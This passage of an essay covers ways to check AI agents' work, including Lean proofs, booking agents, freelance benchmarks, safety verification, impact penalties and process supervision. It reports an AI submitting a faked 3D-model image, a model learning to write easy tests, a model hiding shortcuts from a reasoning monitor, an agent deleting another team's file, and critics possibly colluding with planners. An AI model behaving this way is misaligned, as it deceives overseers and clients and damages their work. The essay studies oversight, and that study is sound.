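| Few side effects | Yes, on an isolated computer | Some | Depends on the agent's access |
| Cheap checking | Usually | Yes, for the terms | No |
| Independent competitors | Hardly needed | Partly | Partly |
| Something to lose | Hardly needed | The seller has | The supplier has, the agent hasn't |

### A proof that software can check

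Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that software can check every step. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP problem, and both included Lean versions.

The theorem is about two quantities calculated from an n × n table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. They are nearly the same sum, except that some terms in the determinant have minus signs. A computer can find the determinant with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of n. The new proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the number of operations must be at least

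- exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) in Anthropic's proof, and
- exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) in OpenAI's,

where Ω means "at least some constant times". Any fixed power nᶜ equals exp(c × log n), and both exponents eventually overtake c × log n, whatever c is.

Anthropic's bound is stronger, but a principal who had asked only for a proof of VP ≠ VNP would have to accept either. The check on the ETH sale has the same limitation, since 1,990 and 2,004 USDC both pass.

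Otherwise, proof is close to an ideal case. The file contains everything Lean needs to check the proof, and a failed proof harms nobody. Competition and bonds hardly matter, because provers can't make a false step valid by agreeing with each other.

Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it, but it sometimes needs a lot of computing power. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts the Lean versions of the two VP ≠ VNP proofs at 73,000 and 440,000 lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check 13 million lines that Anthropic had generated for Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The blogger also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could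 in theory delete files.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the one the principal meant. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, under which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

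That mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would reveal the error. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the writer required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so Lean would accept a one-line proof.

Of 290 results OpenAI had published with Lean code by November 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw only that the code passes could easily assume it did.

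Checking a statement can take a lot of reading. A proposed Lean statement of the still-open Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's standard library. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved, depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions. Xena reported that nobody its writer had met claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and described the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement was right. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formal mathematics, warns that people must still check that each formal statement matches the original.

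This still saves people a lot of work. A mathematician who wants to rely on the VP ≠ VNP proofs can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement, and let Lean check the tens of thousands of lines between them. Aaronson thinks this gives much more certainty than a journal would normally require.

### Booking a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to book flights and a hotel for a weekend in Lisbon for no more than $1,500. Software can compare the dates, times and total price with the booking records. It can't check whether the hotel is quiet, which the user will find out during the stay.

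The user also cares about more than price. One flight home might cost $420 and leave at 5.50 a.m., while another costs $470 and leaves at ten. Both fit the budget, and an agent that minimises cost will choose the first. If the user had said that avoiding a dawn departure was worth $80, software could add $80 to the first fare, making it $500, and choose the second. But the user would have to put similar prices on stopovers, neighbourhoods and breakfast. Most people only discover such preferences when they see the options, so a shortlist from the agent would probably serve them better than a longer constraint.

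Flights and hotels don't settle together either. The agent might buy the flights and then find that the hotel has sold out. It can imitate atomic settlement by making refundable bookings and cancelling the first if the second fails. This works only until the cancellation deadline, and refundable bookings often cost more. They might add $60 to the trip, whereas a blockchain provides the same protection for the cost of a failed transaction.

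The agent also needs access to personal information, which creates a risk of side effects. It could spend loyalty points the user was saving, or send passport details to a company that doesn't need them. Neither would show up in a check of the dates and the total.

Competition helps, but different websites aren't always competitors. Booking Holdings, for example, owns Booking.com, Priceline and Agoda. And even if a travel company refunds the money for a bad hotel, the customer has still lost the weekend.

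### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work that is much harder to reduce to conditions. Its 240 freelance projects include animation, architecture and data analysis. Each comes with the original brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

They first tried scoring the work against detailed checklists, but an agent's design could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. Human evaluators now compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agree with each other more than 94 per cent of the time, which suggests that "acceptable to a client" has a fairly stable meaning even though nobody has written it down as a list.

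When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

Someone still has to find out which 41 projects in 100 are the good ones. Suppose a client tries an agent first and hires a professional if the result isn't acceptable. Let H be the professional's price, p the chance that the agent succeeds, a the agent's cost and c the cost of judging its work. Trying the agent first saves money if

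a + c < p × H

For a $200 project, the agent and the judge together could cost at most $5 at the October 2025 success rate, and up to $82.60 at a success rate of 41.3 per cent. At the higher rate, human judges are affordable for many projects, but only if judging takes much less time than doing the work.

An AI judge would be cheaper, but it performed poorly when the Center for AI Safety tested the approach in mid-2026. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that automated judges ranked the newer models roughly in the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times. If a judge accepts 2.5 times as many projects as people do, people would reject at least 60 per cent of what it accepts. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a 3D model. A judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape, which requires some of the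 same skills as making it.

AI critics were more useful during the work than as final judges. The agents in that round worked with a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back for changes. A critic can improve the work even if it misses most faults, but a final judgement that unreliable gives the client very little assurance.

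Even this index leaves out much of the work that is hardest to check. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client and projects whose results take time to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes a test in which expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. A plausible cause is that automatic checks can score millions of practice attempts during training, so models get the most practice at tasks that already have such checks.

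Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, so scores can overstate or understate what AI does in real use.

The rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year counts against the claim that the gap is growing, because it occurred on projects that only people could judge. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* adds that yes-or-no verdicts can conceal progress. It gave one research task to 12 models released over three years and found steady improvement, even among early models whose attempts would all have counted as failures.

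Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work, and the results depended heavily on the measure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65 per cent on average. Yet none of the six models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Partial credit is the better guide to how fast AI is improving, but a principal deciding whether to use a piece of work needs to know whether it is acceptable, and by that measure there is clearly a large gap, whether or not it is growing.

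### Checking a plan before anyone acts

Most open-ended work is hard to undo, so one way to extend outcome checks is to apply them to a plan before anyone carries it out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a family of systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must prove that, if the world model is right, the system will meet the specification or the probability of a violation is below some limit.

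This combines Hoare's proofs about programs with the freedom that an intent gives a solver. The AI system can be arbitrarily complicated, because the verifier checks only the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that society already demands high safety standards of critical infrastructure and should demand at least as much of equally critical AI systems. Developers would have to supply evidence of safety for systems above a certain level of risk.

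The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Let ε be the highest probability of harm that the proof allows, and δ the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

If the proof limits ε to one in a million but the model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious error, the overall limit is still about one in a hundred.

Building the model would be an enormous task. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains Dalrymple's early thinking, compares the model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, written in a formal language that people can verify. Very capable language models would do most of the writing, and because scientific theories compete, the result would be a collection of models. Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, has since revised the plan. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he notes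 that a later programme called Safeguarded AI has largely replaced that draft.

AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs since 2024, which removes one of the main practical objections to the proposal. The world model is now the larger obstacle. If it takes 10,000 lines to state the Hodge conjecture, where every term has an exact meaning, defining harm to a city will take far more, and people will disagree about the definitions. The approach looks most promising where engineers already have good models and clear limits, as with the voltage on a power grid, and offers little for tasks like designing a logo.

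### Competing plans and separate critics

Drexler proposes an "open agency," which works more like an intent market. Several AI models suggest different plans for a goal, and other models help people compare them. People then choose a plan, whereas an auction would pick the one with the highest score. Agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules.

The main attraction is that a rejected plan does no harm, because the competition happens before anyone acts. This makes much of the work reversible. The small steps limit the damage from a bad plan that gets through. Suppose each step can lose at most $100, and a review after each step has a 50 per cent chance of noticing that the plan is going wrong. Noticing takes two steps on average, so the expected loss is at most $200, even if the whole plan has a budget of $5,000.

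That calculation assumes that each review is a new chance to notice the problem. If every critic has the same blind spot, more reviews won't help. The faked 3D model shows that an AI judge can share the weaknesses of the agent it judges. Critics could also learn to cooperate with planners, much as simulated sellers learned to keep prices high. Using different models, and rewarding critics for finding faults instead of approving plans, would reduce these risks but not remove them.

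A reply on LessWrong to *the open agency model* questions whether dividing a system into parts makes its goals easier to change, since corporations and totalitarian regimes have many parts and can still be very hard to redirect. This is a fair objection to the claim that structure alone makes a system safe. It is weaker against the narrower case for writing plans where critics and people can read them, because a principal can reject a written plan without changing anyone's goals.

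### Contracts that can't cover everything

Economists and lawyers have long known that people who write contracts can't foresee every situation. Economists call the ideal contract, which would state what to do in every situation, a complete contingent contract. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) compares a perfectly specified AI objective to this ideal. Even if only 20 yes-or-no facts could affect what the principal wants, such a contract would have to cover 2²⁰ situations, or just over a million.

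*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that the reward given to an AI system is incomplete in the same way. If there is a vase in the way when a human mover carries boxes across a room, the mover walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention it, because people interpret contracts using law, custom and what the customer would obviously say if asked. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. The paper therefore suggests research on AI that can fill the gaps in its instructions as people do.

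The argument applies to dictated steps as well as outcomes. A list of moves for the robot would also fail if someone moved the vase. Token swaps limit the damage from a gap in the constraint, because the user can lose at most the tokens they have signed to sell. An agent with access to someone's email, bank account and files can do far more damage through a similar gap.

CoW DAO's ban on "other malicious behavior" already fills gaps much as law and custom do for human contracts, with the DAO's members as judges. This works because CoW DAO admits a limited number of solvers and cases are rare. An online store with a million agent purchases a day would need a way to judge them that takes much less work.

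### Effort moves to whatever earns the reward

Checking part of a job can make the rest of it worse. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. They concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even if the employer can measure one of the tasks very accurately.

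For example, suppose an agent has 10 hours to write a program and divides them between features, which tests can measure, and clear code, which they can't. Let m be the hours spent on features and u the hours spent on clear code, and suppose the program is worth m × u to the principal.

| What the agent's reward depends on | m | u | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it follows a request to divide its time equally | 5 | 5 | 25 |
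| The number of features | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching a minimum that takes 4 hours | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The last row supports using constraints rather than objectives. Once the agent has met a minimum, it gains nothing more from the measured task and can spend the remaining time on what the principal asked for. But constraints lose this advantage if agents compete on the measured task, as solvers compete on surplus.

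The example also assumes that the agent will do unmeasured work when it has no reason not to. People often do such work out of professional pride. An AI agent has to get a similar motivation from training, and agents that learn to optimize for their grader's score may have little of it.

### Side effects that nobody listed

Because a constraint rules out only the side effects its writer has thought of, some researchers have looked for a general measure of disturbance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalise an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In simplified form,

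score = R − λ × average of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve another goal i afterwards, and λ is the weight given to disturbance.

Suppose an agent has to free up storage space, like the one in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file. Of two other goals, one is to produce a report that needs the file. Deleting the file cuts the agent's ability to produce the report from 0.9 to 0, while moving it elsewhere leaves that ability at 0.9. Neither action affects the second goal, so the average loss across the two goals is 0.45 for deleting the file and 0 for moving it. With R = 1 and λ = 2, deleting the file scores 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1 and moving it scores 1. The agent therefore moves the file, although nobody told it to protect that file.

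The method has worked in small simulated worlds. Elsewhere, somebody has to choose the other goals and the value of λ, and if λ is too high the agent will do nothing useful. "Doing nothing" is also a poor standard for an agent that is already driving a car.

Comparing results with the starting state can cause a different problem. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated it in 2018 with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. An agent that loses points for any change from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt so that nobody can eat it.

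Listing what may change is often easier than listing what may not. CoW Protocol does this by limiting itself to the token the user signed to sell. A company could let the storage agent delete only files in a temporary folder, which would protect every other team's files without naming any of them. But the agent then couldn't remove a useless file anywhere else.

### Supervising the steps

A principal can also judge how the agent works. In process supervision, a person or another model evaluates each step, and training rewards good steps, either in addition to good results or instead of them. This can catch a forbidden method that leads to an acceptable result. It also works when the result will not appear for years.

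Early experiments compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, with less labelling. But getting the reasoning right required feedback on steps, or a model trained to imitate it. Their best systems reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4 per cent, from 14 per cent in earlier work. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and trained a model on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. It picked a correct solution from many attempts 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a model trained on final answers.

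The labelling takes a lot of time. If an agent takes 1,000 steps on a freelance project and a person spends 30 seconds labelling each one, the labelling takes more than eight hours. The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours to do from scratch.

Supervision also limits the agent to steps that the supervisor recognises as good, so it loses the chance to find a better method than the principal knows. Lean avoids this problem because its rules determine whether a step is valid, even if no person understands why the step is useful. Few kinds of work outside formal proof have such rules.

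*MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) tests a compromise in which the supervisor scores each step by how useful it is likely to be, and later results don't affect that score. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training on the final result, it learned to write easy tests. The new method removed that incentive, because passing the tests later didn't raise the score for writing them. However, the supervisor has to foresee which steps will help, and an agent trained this way will miss good strategies that the supervisor doesn't recognize.

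Supervisors should probably score an agent's actions and not its private reasoning. In a 2026 training run, Google's penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, and the model then mentioned shortcuts less and hid more of them.

### Combining limits, permissions and review

These methods can be combined. For the weekend in Lisbon, the user could sign conditions on the dates and the $1,500 total. The agent's permissions could let it search, make refundable bookings and send passport details to the chosen airline, but nothing else. It would need the user's approval to buy anything non-refundable. The permissions would keep the agent from using the loyalty points, which the conditions don't cover, and the user could look at the hotel while they can still cancel.

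Human attention is the scarcest part of this arrangement, so the principal has to decide where to use it. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong despite passing the automatic checks, L the loss that nobody could recover, and r the chance that a reviewer would notice. A review is worth its cost c if

r × p × L > c

Suppose a non-refundable flight costs $900, there is a 5 per cent chance that the agent has misunderstood something, and a user who reviewed the booking would notice the mistake 80 per cent of the time. The review saves $36 on average, which is worth a few minutes. If the same flight is refundable for a $10 fee, the review saves 40 cents on average, and the agent should go ahead without it.

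Users can catch more mistakes when the agent asks about fewer actions. A user who has to approve every search may soon approve everything without reading, as people do with cookie notices. If r, the chance of noticing a mistake, falls from 80 to 10 per cent, the review of the $900 flight saves only $4.50.

A freelance project needs a different mix of safeguards. Software can confirm that the files open and have the right format, and an isolated workspace can keep the agent away from the client's other data, but a person has to judge whether the design is any good. A client who buys hundreds of designs could have an expert inspect a random tenth of them and charge the supplier for each bad one. As with a dishonest solver, the charge would have to exceed ten times what the supplier gains from passing off bad work. The expert would also have to open the 3D model, because a client who looks only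 at the picture could inspect every project and still miss the fake.
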